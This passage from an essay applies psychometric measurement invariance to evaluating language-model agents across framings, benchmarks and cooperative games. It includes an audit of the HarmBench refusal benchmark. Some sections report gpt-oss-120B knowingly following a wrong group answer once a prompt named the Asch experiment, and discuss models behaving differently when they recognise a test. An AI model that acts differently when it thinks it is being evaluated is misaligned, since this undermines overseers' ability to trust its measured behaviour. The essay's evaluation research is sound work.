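X is the score, ξ is the trait behind it, g is the group (here, mostly the framing), and F is the distribution of scores. Once we know an agent's trait, knowing its group doesn't help us predict its score. Average scores may still differ between groups, as long as the trait explains the difference.

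Researchers usually check this in steps. They take the factor model and add an intercept, which is the expected score of an agent whose trait is at zero:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

| Level | What must match across framings | What the evaluator may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which factor | Only whether the items reflect the same attributes |
| Metric, or weak | The loadings as well | Gaps between agents, and how strongly the trait relates to other things |
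| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts as well | Averages, and scores against a common pass mark |

A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires equal error variance, and Meredith argued that fair hiring and admissions depend on it. When there is a pass mark, error variance changes the chance of passing even if the expected score stays the same. An agent with an expected score of 50 passes a mark of 55 about 16% of the time if the error has a standard deviation of 5, but about 31% of the time if the standard deviation is 10.

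### Three framings in numbers

Suppose commitment-keeping has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across agents, and the evaluator tests it in three framings. The table leaves out the error for now.

| | Framing A | Framing B | Framing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Loading | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Score of an agent with trait −1 | 40 | 25 | 48 |
| Score of an agent with trait 0 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
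| Score of an agent with trait 1 | 60 | 45 | 52 |
| Trait needed to score 55 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Framing B lowers every agent's score by 15 points. The agents' order and the gaps between them stay the same, but a pass mark of 55 requires more of the trait in B than in A. If the trait follows a bell curve, about 31% of agents pass in A and 2% in B. An evaluator who knows the shift can correct for it by setting the pass mark in B at 40, which requires the same level of the trait as 55 in A. Tests of people often have the same problem. *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index*, a study of a well-being questionnaire, found equal loadings but unequal intercepts across sex, age and marital status. The average scores of married and single people therefore don't show which group is doing better.

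Framing C has the same average as A, so comparing averages would not reveal the difference between them. But agents that are 20 points apart in A are only 4 points apart in C. With an error of 5 points, the score's reliability is 0.80 in A and 0.14 in C, and an agent with trait 1 outscores an agent with trait −1 only 71% of the time in C. Rescaling the scores afterwards would not fix this, because it would increase the error by the same factor.

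*Consequences of Disregarding Metric Invariance on Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Psychological Tests* (Blanco-Canitrot, Alvarado and Ondé, 2018) used a simulation to examine what happens when clinicians ignore such differences. *Clinical Psychometrics*, an editorial that summarises the simulation, reports over-diagnosis in some samples and near-random diagnosis in others. A shifted intercept could cause the over-diagnosis, and a weak loading could cause the near-random diagnosis.

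The example assumes that the agents' trait is the same in every framing, which scores alone can't confirm. If every item drops by 15 points, the intercepts may have fallen or the agents may have become less committed, and the data would look the same. Researchers who compare human groups assume that at least one item or test works equally well in all groups, then judge the others against it. An evaluator who compares framings can instead settle the question by defining the trait, because the same agents take both versions. If commitment-keeping is defined as a stable property of the agent, the whole drop comes from the test, but if it is defined as commitment towards a particular partner, some of the drop may be a real change in the trait. Either definition is reasonable, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the scores.

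### Why equal predictions can be a bad sign

A test has prediction invariance if the same regression equation, with the same intercept and weights, predicts the outcome in every group or scenario. This doesn't prove that the test is unbiased, because Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that prediction invariance and measurement invariance generally conflict when the groups differ in their average level of the trait.

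For example, suppose the test works as in framing A, with an error of 5 points, for two groups of models. The second group comes from developers who train hard for cooperation, and its average trait is 1 instead of 0. The negotiation result is 50 + 8 × trait in both groups, so the test and the negotiation each work the same way for both. Now suppose a model from each group scores 60. The average score in the first group is 50, so that model's 60 is probably partly luck, and the best estimate of its trait is 0.8. The average in the second group is 60, so the best estimate there is 1. The predicted negotiation result is therefore 56.4 for the first model and 58 for the second.

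A correct prediction therefore needs a different intercept for each group, even though the test is invariant. The intercepts differ by 8 × (1 − 0.80) × 1 = 1.6 points, which is the effect of the trait times the unreliable share of the score times the difference in average trait. One equation would fit both groups only if the test were biased, giving the second group 2.5 points more than the first for the same trait. With an invariant test, the intercepts are equal if the test has no error or the groups have the same average trait.

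In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) complained that psychologists had ignored this result for almost a decade. Two years after Millsap's paper, the profession's testing standards still described equal regression equations as a broadly accepted definition of an unbiased test. Other researchers had declared the question of test bias dead because the equations hardly ever differed, which Borsboom considered a reason to examine the tests more closely.

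Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, checked both kinds of invariance with data on the SAT, an American admissions test, from 176 colleges and universities. They rejected equal intercepts for the mathematics section in 74.5% of the student cohorts comparing Black and White students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same level of the underlying factor. Some differences in prediction came from measurement error, since nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences in prediction intercepts were no longer significant once the analysis allowed for error in the predictors.

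*Measurement invariance versus selection invariance* shows that applying one pass mark to two groups with different averages produces different error rates in each group, even when the test is invariant. A larger share of suitable candidates pass in the group with the higher average, while a larger share of unsuitable candidates fail in the other. An evaluator who uses one test to certify models from strong and weak developers should expect these differences even if nothing is wrong with the test.

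Millsap's conflict matters less when comparing framings than when comparing groups of models, because the same agents face every framing and so have the same average level of the trait, at least on the first definition above. Prediction weights may still change between scenarios for a reason unrelated to the test, such as keeping promises mattering more in a negotiation than in scheduling a meeting.

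### Human tests given to models

The most extreme change of group is from people to language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a standard personality inventory. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in people's answers but only 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. In GPT-4's answers, the item loaded almost as strongly (0.24) on neuroticism.

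This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 470 people had different personalities, whereas the 100 runs came from one model with the same instructions. If GPT-4 had a perfectly stable personality, the runs would differ only by chance, and every loading would be meaningless. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also report that invariance failed when they created variation in other ways, such as giving the model different personas.

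More usefully, they warn that a model can get a human-looking average by agreeing with everything. In one human sample, average scores on the inventory's five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Many of the items are reversed, so that agreement counts against the trait. A model that answers "agree a little" to everything gets a 4 on the ordinary items and a 2 on the reversed ones, and so averages 3. Contreras describes earlier research in which three language models leaned towards agreeing with both kinds of item, by up to 1.5 points, and high internal consistency did not reveal the problem.

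A score isn't guaranteed to mean the same thing for different language models either. Sühr and colleagues point to MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training that raises accuracy in one subject by ten percentage points adds about 176 correct answers in law but only 30 in chemistry. Two models with the same total may therefore have reached it in very different ways, and it would be odd to call a model more intelligent because its extra training was in law rather than chemistry.

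Checking that the factors match also takes more care than researchers sometimes give it. A common measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares the loadings x and y of the same items in two groups:

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

By convention, a coefficient of 0.85 counts as fair similarity and 0.95 as practical equality. But the coefficient can exceed 0.95 even when the order of the loadings is reversed. If three items load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one group and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the other, the coefficient is 0.97, because all the loadings are positive and of similar size.

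Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found the same problem in real data. They gave 37 language models the profiles of Lithuanian employees, had them answer four questionnaires in character, and compared the resulting factors with those of 263 real employees. They also shuffled the item labels 500 times to measure how much similarity chance would produce. On the work engagement questionnaire, the similarity coefficient averaged 0.86, compared with 0.76 for shuffled items. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance, including one that scored 0.856 and so passed the conventional threshold. On the work performance questionnaire, the average was slightly lower, at 0.83, but shuffled items averaged only 0.37, and all 30 models with a usable solution beat chance. Evaluators should therefore report the shuffled figure next to the real one.

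### When the story around a game changes

Some changes to a prompt shouldn't affect a model's answers, such as labelling the options with numbers instead of letters. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small open models two personality questionnaires while varying the persona, the wording of the persona, the instructions, the wording of the items and the answer symbols. In most of the models, changing the instructions or the symbols affected the answers more than rephrasing the persona or the item did. For a substantial share of items, such superficial changes explained more of the variation than the choice of persona. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may well be more consistent.

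The story around a game is harder to judge because it may contain real information. In experiments with people, calling the same game a Wall Street venture or a community effort changes how they play. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) tested three models, now several generations old, on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games with different payoffs, and also varied the story. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the story and showed little grasp of the payoffs. GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 took account of both, although GPT-4 tended to treat the other games as versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Framing the Game* (2025), a later study of context in games, criticises this and similar work as limited in scope and method.

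The old result still illustrates a difficulty absent from framings A, B and C. If a story changes one model's score a lot and another's hardly at all, no single shift or rescaling of the scores describes its effect. For example, two models might both score 60 among colleagues, then 58 and 30 among rivals. The evaluator can't correct the rival scores with a formula and has to measure each model in that framing.

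Whether a model is wrong to respond to the story depends on the game. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a purely selfish player does better by defecting whatever the partner does, so a hint about the partner shouldn't change its choice. In a Stag Hunt, two players each get 4 if both hunt the stag, a player who hunts it alone gets 0, and a player who hunts hare always gets 3. Hunting the stag is better only if the chance that the partner joins in is above 75%. If the word "rival" lowers a player's estimate of that chance from 80% to 60%, switching to hare is sound reasoning. An evaluator can separate this reasoning from a mere reaction to the word by telling the agent in both framings how often partners cooperate.

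### Conforming, or recognising the experiment

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors in about a third of cases. A language model that does the same may be responding to social pressure, but its training data probably includes descriptions of Asch's study, so it may instead be reproducing the known result.

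In 2026, researchers tried to separate these explanations in an experiment on three open-weight models. One version of the prompt named the Asch experiment, and the other presented the same task as routine. The researchers also ran the task with invented strings of symbols instead of lines, because the models were less likely to have seen these in training. Without the name, each model gave the wrong answer at most 1% of the time. With the name, the two Llama models still hardly ever conformed, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83% of cases with lines and 39% with symbols. In some replies, it gave the correct answer and then said it would follow the group.

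The name clearly affected gpt-oss-120B's behaviour, but it's less clear why. The model may have recognised the experiment, or it may have taken the word "conformity" as an instruction. Naming the task after another experiment would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers hadn't yet tried it.

The choice of lines or symbols mattered most when the prompt named the experiment and described the agent as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. Llama 3.3 70B then conformed in 46% of cases with lines and only 4% with symbols, which looks more like memory of a famous study than a general tendency to conform. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 97% of cases with lines and 86% with symbols. The symbol task was somewhat harder for the Llama models, so the comparison between models is rough.

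The named and unnamed versions are two framings of one test, but they don't measure the same thing. All three models score zero on the unnamed version, while on the named version one model scores differently from the other two, possibly because of its willingness to play a part.

"This looks like a test" and "this looks like ordinary work" can also be treated as two framings of any evaluation. Models probably differ in how often they notice a test and in how they respond, which can change their ranking. The evaluator could subtract the difference if every model kept, say, 10% more promises when it noticed a test. A gap between scores on obvious and disguised tests is good evidence that the scores depend on recognition. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that they don't, because the models may have recognised the disguised tests too.

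### An audit of a refusal benchmark

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether HarmBench, one of the benchmarks behind Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' refusal factor, measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators of cooperation could run the same kind of check. The study analysed 81 models' answers to 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. A model passed an item only if two language-model judges both gave its answer full marks. The researchers had considered three other refusal datasets, but the models passed 92% to 94% of those items, which left too little variation to analyse.

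They first hid a fifth of the pass and fail results and predicted them from the rest, using five different random splits. If one tendency explains the results, giving each model a single trait level should predict them about as well as giving it several. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual result, so lower is better. Always predicting the overall pass rate, 67%, would score about 0.63.

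| Traits per model | Form of the prediction rule | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | All items equally sharp | 0.330 |
| One | Sharpness varies, plus a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 |
| Three (direct, contextual, copyright) | All items equally sharp | 0.263 |
| Three (direct, contextual, copyright) | Sharpness varies | 0.258 |
| Seven (by subject of the harm) | Sharpness varies | 0.255 |

The best one-trait rule typically gave the true outcome a probability of about 72%, and the three-trait rule about 77%. The three-trait rule predicted better on all five splits with fewer fitted numbers, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its lead. Using seven traits instead of three added almost nothing. Direct and contextual refusal correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. The weaker correlations for copyright make sense because whether a model reproduces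 a song lyric depends partly on whether it memorised the lyric.

The audit's log-loss of 0.470 for a one-trait rule with varying sharpness but no minimum chance of passing deserves less weight, because the fitting procedure probably failed to find good values. The rule fitted even the training results worse than the rule with equal sharpness, which is a special case of it. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, the same kind of rule did much better, at 0.293 against 0.278 for two traits. Using more than one trait still helped, but by much less.

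They then looked for differential item functioning, a difference between groups on an item that remains after matching them on the trait. The groups were 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts models into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band:

Odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of passes and failures in one group, C and D are those in the other, and N is the number of models in the band. Suppose 3 of 7, 5 of 7 and 6 of 7 models from one developer pass an item in the low, middle and high ability bands, compared with 1 of 4, 2 of 4 and 2 of 3 from the other. The ratio is 2.5, so the first developer's models have 2.5 times the odds of passing that the other's models of the same ability have. With so few models, chance often produces such ratios. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000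 datasets without any group difference and flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than the largest ratio in 95% of them.

Matching models on a single refusal score flagged 13 items, but matching them separately on direct, contextual and copyright refusal flagged only one. This is probably because models with the same total can have different strengths. If one developer's models refuse more copyright requests and the other's refuse more contextual ones, models with equal totals will differ on both kinds of item. Closed and open models had average pass rates of 78% and 51%, yet comparing them flagged no items even with the single score. A large difference between groups therefore doesn't by itself show that items work differently for them.

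The strict threshold partly explains why most of the flags disappeared. Under a milder rule that judges each item by its own 95% limit, about 20 of the 398 items should exceed the limit by chance, but 94 did with the single score and 50 did with three separate scores. Some differences between the developers probably remain, although similarities among models from the same developer can inflate these counts.

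Narrower matching can also hide real differences. If one developer's models were better at refusing all copyright requests, matching on the copyright score would hide that difference. Millsap and Meredith (1992) warned in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that checks based only on observed scores can't, in general, establish bias or its absence. Stewart and colleagues match on estimated traits instead, but they estimate those traits from the same items they are checking for bias. If they used the badly fitted one-trait rule for those estimates, poor matching may also explain some of the 13 flags.

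### Running the check with framings as the groups

Framings have a big advantage over developers as groups because each model can take every item in both versions and serve as its own match, so ability bands are unnecessary. The evaluator needs to run each version at least twice to learn how much scores vary between identical runs. For example, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that switching a questionnaire from Lithuanian to English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points between two identical runs.

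*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses a paired design of this kind, with nine models and two prompts. For each matched pair of runs, it subtracts the score under prompt A from the score under prompt B and divides by the width of the scale. It then averages these differences both with their signs, which shows whether scores shift overall, and without them, which shows how much individual scores change. In the worked example, both averages are 15 points between framings A and B. Between A and C, strong agents lose points and weak ones gain them, so the signed average is zero and a test of it alone would miss the change. The average without signs is 6.4 points, even before any error.

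With pass and fail items, the evaluator can also copy the hidden-answer test from the HarmBench audit, by fitting three prediction rules to the results from both framings:

1. One trait per model, with each item equally difficult in both framings.
2. One trait per model, with difficulties that may differ between framings.
3. A separate trait for each model in each framing.

If the second rule predicts hidden answers better than the first, some items have become harder or easier, as in framing B. If the third does better still, the framing changes how the models rank, and a score from one framing is a poor predictor of a score from the other. The hidden answers should include every answer from some models. Stewart and colleagues hid only single answers, from models whose other answers they had used to fit the rules, so their test doesn't show how well a rule works for a new model.

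A panel of 20 models is large enough to estimate the 15-point shift between A and B to within about 3.3 points, assuming an error of 5 points in each framing. The panel is far too small to judge individual items. Suppose 13 models pass an item among colleagues and 8 pass it among rivals, with six passing only the first version and one passing only the second. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight. If the evaluator tests 50 items and corrects for the number of tests, at least 11 of the 20 models would have to switch in the same direction for an item to show a statistically significant difference. It's better to choose a few groups of items in advance, such as those in which keeping a promise costs the agent money, and to test each group as a whole.

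A panel of related models provides less information than its size suggests. The effective number of models for estimating an average is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between relatives in how they respond to the framing. If ρ is 0.5, 80 models in ten families count as about 18 unrelated ones, and 20 models in five families count as 8. More runs of the same models reduce the error in each score but don't raise the effective number of models, so it is better to add new families before adding new versions of old ones.

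A panel this small is usually not enough to fit full factor models for several groups reliably. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė dropped their formal invariance test because the models did not fit reliably, even with 100 simulated respondents for each language model. A test on a small panel can also easily miss a real difference between framings, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that they agree. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If the limit is 3 points and the margin of error is 3.3 points, even an observed difference of zero can't show that the framings are close enough.

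If the check fails because the framing shifts every model's score by a similar amount, the evaluator should set a separate pass mark for each framing. If the loading is weak, the test needs better items or many more runs. If the framing affects models differently, the evaluator should report a score for each framing and rely on the one closest to the target scenario. Deleting the items that behave differently makes the test look invariant, but it may remove the items in which a rival tempts the agent to break a promise. An evaluator needs those items to predict how the agent will treat a rival firm.

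## Predicting performance in a scenario the predictor has not seen

Once the component scores are stable enough to use, the evaluator can try to predict results in a held-out scenario. Researchers also use "predict" for much easier tasks, so readers have to check which data were used to build each prediction rule.

### What the evaluator leaves out

The table lists the usual designs, roughly from the weakest test of a rule to the strongest.

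| Design | What is new to the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same match | Nothing, because the component scores come from the episode being predicted | Promises kept in a negotiation predict the profit from that negotiation |
| New match | Another episode with known agents in a known scenario | Monday's negotiations predict Tuesday's |
| New agents | Models left out when fitting the rule | A rule fitted on 15 models predicts the other five |
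| New framing | Another story with the same rules and payoffs | Results among colleagues predict results among rivals |
| New scenario | Other rules and payoffs | The compute budget and the negotiation predict scheduling |

The order is only rough, since a rule may work for new agents but fail in a new framing, or the reverse. The hardest test leaves out both agents and a scenario.

Coding agents show how much the design matters. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted which tasks such agents would solve on four benchmarks. Each agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the tools and instructions around the model. Their rule adds the two abilities and subtracts the task's difficulty:

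P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

The rule estimates a new task's difficulty from its description, files, tests and reference solution. Ge and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The simple forecast in the table uses only average success rates.

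| What is new | AUC of the rule | AUC of a simple forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A pairing of a known model with a known scaffold | 0.92–0.93 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Tasks from a known benchmark | 0.76–0.84 | 0.66–0.73 |
| A whole benchmark | 0.70–0.74 | 0.57–0.64 |

The rule beats the simple forecast by about 0.06 to 0.13 in every row, so it remains useful, but it performs much worse on a new benchmark than the first row alone would suggest. Combining two kinds of task description slightly improved predictions for new tasks on three of the four benchmarks, but for both new benchmarks it did worse than using one kind alone. The extra detail may have captured peculiarities of the benchmarks used for fitting.

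This rule can't predict how a new language model will perform, because it stores each model's ability under the model's name. An evaluator would need measurements of the new model, which component scores could provide.

### How much 20 models can show

The interval given earlier for a correlation of 0.5 between a component test and a scenario, about 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 unrelated models, comes from a short calculation. The evaluator converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is nearly constant:

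z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

The value of z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.243, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.07 to 1.02, which converts back to correlations of 0.07 to 0.77. Narrowing the correlation interval to between 0.4 and 0.6 would take roughly 210 unrelated models.

If component and scenario scores both follow a bell curve and have correlation r, then in a pair of models, the one with the higher component score also does better in the scenario with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This probability is 67% for a correlation of 0.5, 52% for 0.07 and 78% for 0.77. The test might therefore pick the better model barely more often than a coin toss would, or nearly four times in five.

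Related models widen the interval further, as they did in the comparison of framings. For a correlation, the sampling variance grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂, where m is again the size of each family, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how similar models in the same family are on the component test and in the scenario. With five families of four models and ρ₁ and ρ₂ both at 0.7, the 20 models give about as much information as eight unrelated ones, and the interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. An evaluator who wants to test a rule on new agents should also leave whole families out of the fitting, because a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is hardly new to a rule fitted on its 30-billion-parameter sibling.

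Scenarios are a sample too, usually a smaller one than the sample of models. The invented evaluation has three scenarios, so the evaluator can leave out each in turn and get three tests of transfer, however many models take part. If the rule worked in only half of all scenarios, it would pass all three tests one time in eight. With ten scenarios, it would pass all ten tests about one time in a thousand.

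### Explaining a match and forecasting it

In *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026), eight language models played 928 games in groups of two to five. The five kinds of game included Tragedy of the Commons, where players harvest a shared resource, and Survivor, where they try to eliminate one another. In each round, the players exchanged messages in pairs, privately predicted each other's moves, and then acted. The method is called COMPACT, after these steps.

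Shoresh and colleagues first gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((wⱼ − wᵢ)/400))

GPT-5 had the highest rating, 1603, and Mistral Small the lowest, 1420, so GPT-5 should do better than Mistral Small about 74% of the time. The researchers then measured seven aspects of each player's behaviour in each match: predicting others accurately, being predictable, influencing others, being influenced, being assertive, planning, and learning from earlier rounds. They used the differences between two players' behaviour to predict which would do better.

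| Basis of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| One rating per model | 0.67 |
| One rating per model, adjusted for each game | 0.69 |
| Behaviour, with the same weights in every game | 0.75 |
| Behaviour, with separate weights for each game | 0.82 |

Shoresh and colleagues left out two models at a time and tested the two behavioural rules on matches that involved them. This shows that the link between behaviour and results is not only due to the rules identifying GPT-5 by its habits.

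The behavioural measurements, however, come from the matches whose results they predict, so they are not available before a match is played. In Tragedy of the Commons, assertiveness is the share of the resource that a player takes, which is close to being its score. A judge model rated influence after reading both the conversation and the decisions that followed it.

A forecaster would have to use each model's average behaviour in earlier matches. With fixed weights, those averages reduce to one number per model, like a rating, and Shoresh and colleagues had already chosen the ratings to fit the results as well as possible. For these eight models, average behaviour could therefore hardly do better than 0.67, or than 0.69 with separate averages and weights for each game. Most of the improvement to 0.75 and 0.82 must come from how each model's behaviour varied between matches, which an evaluator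 mostly can't know in advance. Averages might still help with a ninth model that has no rating, but they did not test this.

They also did not hold out any games. The 0.82 depends on weights fitted to results from the same game. Assertiveness was important in all five games, but it helped in some and hurt in others, so an evaluator facing a sixth game would have to work out from its rules whether assertiveness would help or hurt. Component tests without communication also look risky, because the differences between models shrank greatly when Shoresh and colleagues removed the communication stage.

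Each game came with two background stories. Survivor, for instance, was a fight between either cowboys or pirates. A model's behaviour in one story correlated with its behaviour in the other at 0.39 on average within a type of game, and at 0.8 after averaging over all games. These correlations compare a model's whole profile of measurements in one story with its own profile in the other, so they don't show whether the models keep the same order on a single component skill when the story changes. The invented profiles below show the difference between the two comparisons.

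| | Influence | Planning | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, cowboys | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Model A, pirates | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Model B, cowboys | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B, pirates | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Each model's profile in the cowboy story correlates above 0.97 with its profile in the pirate story. Yet an evaluator choosing the more influential model would pick A from the cowboy story and B from the pirate story. Both stories describe a fight, so switching between them is a milder change than turning colleagues into rivals.

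### From economic games to scientific reports

A better design measures the components in one setting and the results in another. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) did this with 41 open-weight models. Each model first played six games from behavioural economics. Copies of that model then formed four teams that cleaned a dataset, modelled it, evaluated the model and wrote a report on one shared budget. A judge model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

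In the Weakest-Link game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and a player's payoff is twice the lowest effort in the group minus the player's own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each player gets 10, but if one player chooses 0 and the rest choose 10, the rest get −10. In the common-pool game, players extract tokens from a shared pool, and whatever they leave is tripled and divided equally. A variant lets them pay to punish members of their own group. In the O-Ring game, players withdraw resources from a shared pool to do their own part of a job, and one poorly done part ruins the whole job.

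The table shows how much each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in a game behaviour. The analysis controlled for the other games, three benchmark scores, model size, and whether the model was a reasoning variant.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, Weakest-Link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution, Collective Risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
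| Withdrawal, O-Ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Extraction, common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Extraction, common pool with punishment | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution to own group, Public Goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

According to the paper's abstract, models that coordinate well in the games write better reports on all three measures. For Weakest-Link effort, the table supports this only for accuracy. Models that made more effort wrote lower-quality reports and left more of them unfinished. The completeness result also depends on how the models' game behaviour was estimated. The main analysis used the science results as well as the games, and found an effect of −0.096. When Kumar and colleagues used the games alone, the effect shrank to −0.022, with an interval that included zero.

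The two common-pool rows are also hard to interpret. A rise of 0.651 in quality would be very large on a scale of 0 to 1, but models that extract a lot without punishment presumably tend to extract a lot with it too. A model one standard deviation higher on both would gain only 0.651 − 0.520, or about 0.13. Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as evidence that a model's response to institutions matters. They may be right, but large coefficients of opposite sign are also typical when a regression can't separate two similar predictors. Both coefficients shrank, to 0.418 and −0.261, when the game behaviour was estimated separately.

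The amount a model withdraws in the O-Ring game is the most consistent predictor, though it's unclear what trait it reflects. The group does best when everyone withdraws 6. If everyone takes less, the job fails, and if they take more, they waste resources, so this is another propensity that can be too weak or too strong. Kumar and colleagues describe the models that withdraw heavily as using too many resources, but elsewhere they describe them as disengaged from the team, even though a disengaged player in this game would withdraw nothing.

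The intervals around these numbers may be much too narrow. Leaving aside the uncertainty in the game measurements, the published equation is

scoreᵢₖ = α + β·θᵢ + γ·xₖ + δ·bᵢ + errorᵢₖ

Here i is the model and k is the condition, such as a certain budget and dataset. θᵢ contains the six game behaviours, and bᵢ contains the model's five other characteristics. The equation treats the errors in the 3,473 conditions as independent. But if a model often makes mistakes when calling its tools, it will do worse in all of its conditions, about 85 on average, and the equation will treat them as 85 separate pieces of evidence about its game behaviour. The 11 coefficients for game behaviours and model characteristics depend on differences between only 41 models, many of them related.

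Let ρ be the share of the leftover variance that belongs to the model rather than the condition. The game scores are the same in all of a model's conditions, so the equation understates the variance of their coefficients by a factor of about 1 + 84ρ. The interval for Weakest-Link effort and accuracy runs from 0.008 to 0.030, and it would include zero if ρ were above roughly 0.024. If ρ were 0.2, all such intervals would be about four times as wide. The interval for the O-Ring effect on completeness would then run from about −0.33 to −0.14, which still excludes zero. Kumar and colleagues don't report ρ for this equation. Their separate analysis of behaviour in the games includes a term for each model, and adding the same term here would correct the intervals.

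They also fitted the equation to every task and model, so the study shows an association across settings but not that the equation can predict results it was not fitted to. A fairer test would fit the equation without one of the four science tasks and one family of models, then predict the missing results. The games are quick enough to make this worthwhile. One round of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science run, and about 20 rounds were enough for a stable profile.

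### Describing the scenario as well as the agent

A rule can only set suitable weights for a new scenario if it uses some information about what the scenario requires. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, address this by putting tasks and models on the same scales. They rate how much of each ability a task demands, and work out a model's level from the demands it can meet. Suppose a model solves most tasks rated 2 for understanding other minds and few of those rated 4. Its level is about 3, and it will probably fail a new task rated 5. A separate predictor uses the demand ratings to forecast success on individual items, including items from new benchmarks.

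Unlike difficulty estimated from pass rates, the ratings don't depend on which models took the test, which makes the method attractive for a scenario nobody has run. It fits cooperation less well. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same scales to choose small subsets of benchmark questions, with GPT-4o rating each question from 0 to 5 on 18 rubrics. Only one of the dimensions it lists, "mind modelling and social cognition", is about dealing with others. The supplier negotiation and the meeting scheduling might get the same rating on that dimension but need different social skills. The dimensions also leave out propensities, as do Google DeepMind's ten faculties.

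The organisers of a 2024 contest tried something similar with social scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that 25 teams wrote scaffolds for the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams developed them on public scenarios, and the organisers scored them on 14 new ones. Before the contest, the organisers had tagged each environment with the skills they thought it required, such as persuasion or negotiation.

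The tags for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Rules that combined the tags with the environment and the agent's role predicted held-back scores better than each agent's average did, though for some agents every rule did worse than the average. But the 14 scenarios were variations on the same five environments, with different times, places, numbers of players and partners. The rules also used the identity of the environment, so they would have less information to use in a new one. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests that even these variations exposed overfitting.

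The contest ended with a tournament in which five of the leading agents and a standard reference agent played one another. The agent ranked first on the 14 scenarios came last of the six by Elo rating, and the one ranked fourth won. The rank correlation between the two stages was −0.14. However, the five leaders had entered the tournament within 26 Elo points of each other, so the first should have beaten the fifth only about 54% of the time. Three other ways of ranking the tournament put the early leader fourth, which raises the correlation to 0.26. When an evaluator has already discarded the weak agents, the remaining ones differ too little for their earlier scores to predict much.

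### Does the order of models survive a change of domain?

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on three very different tasks: steering a drone through uncertain wind, assigning patients to levels of urgency, and investing money. In each task, a model rated the situation's risk from 0 to 100 and made a decision that could be more or less cautious. Sun and colleagues then fitted a curve relating the ratings to the decisions, to distinguish models that rate dangerous situations as safe from models that rate them as risky but still make incautious decisions.

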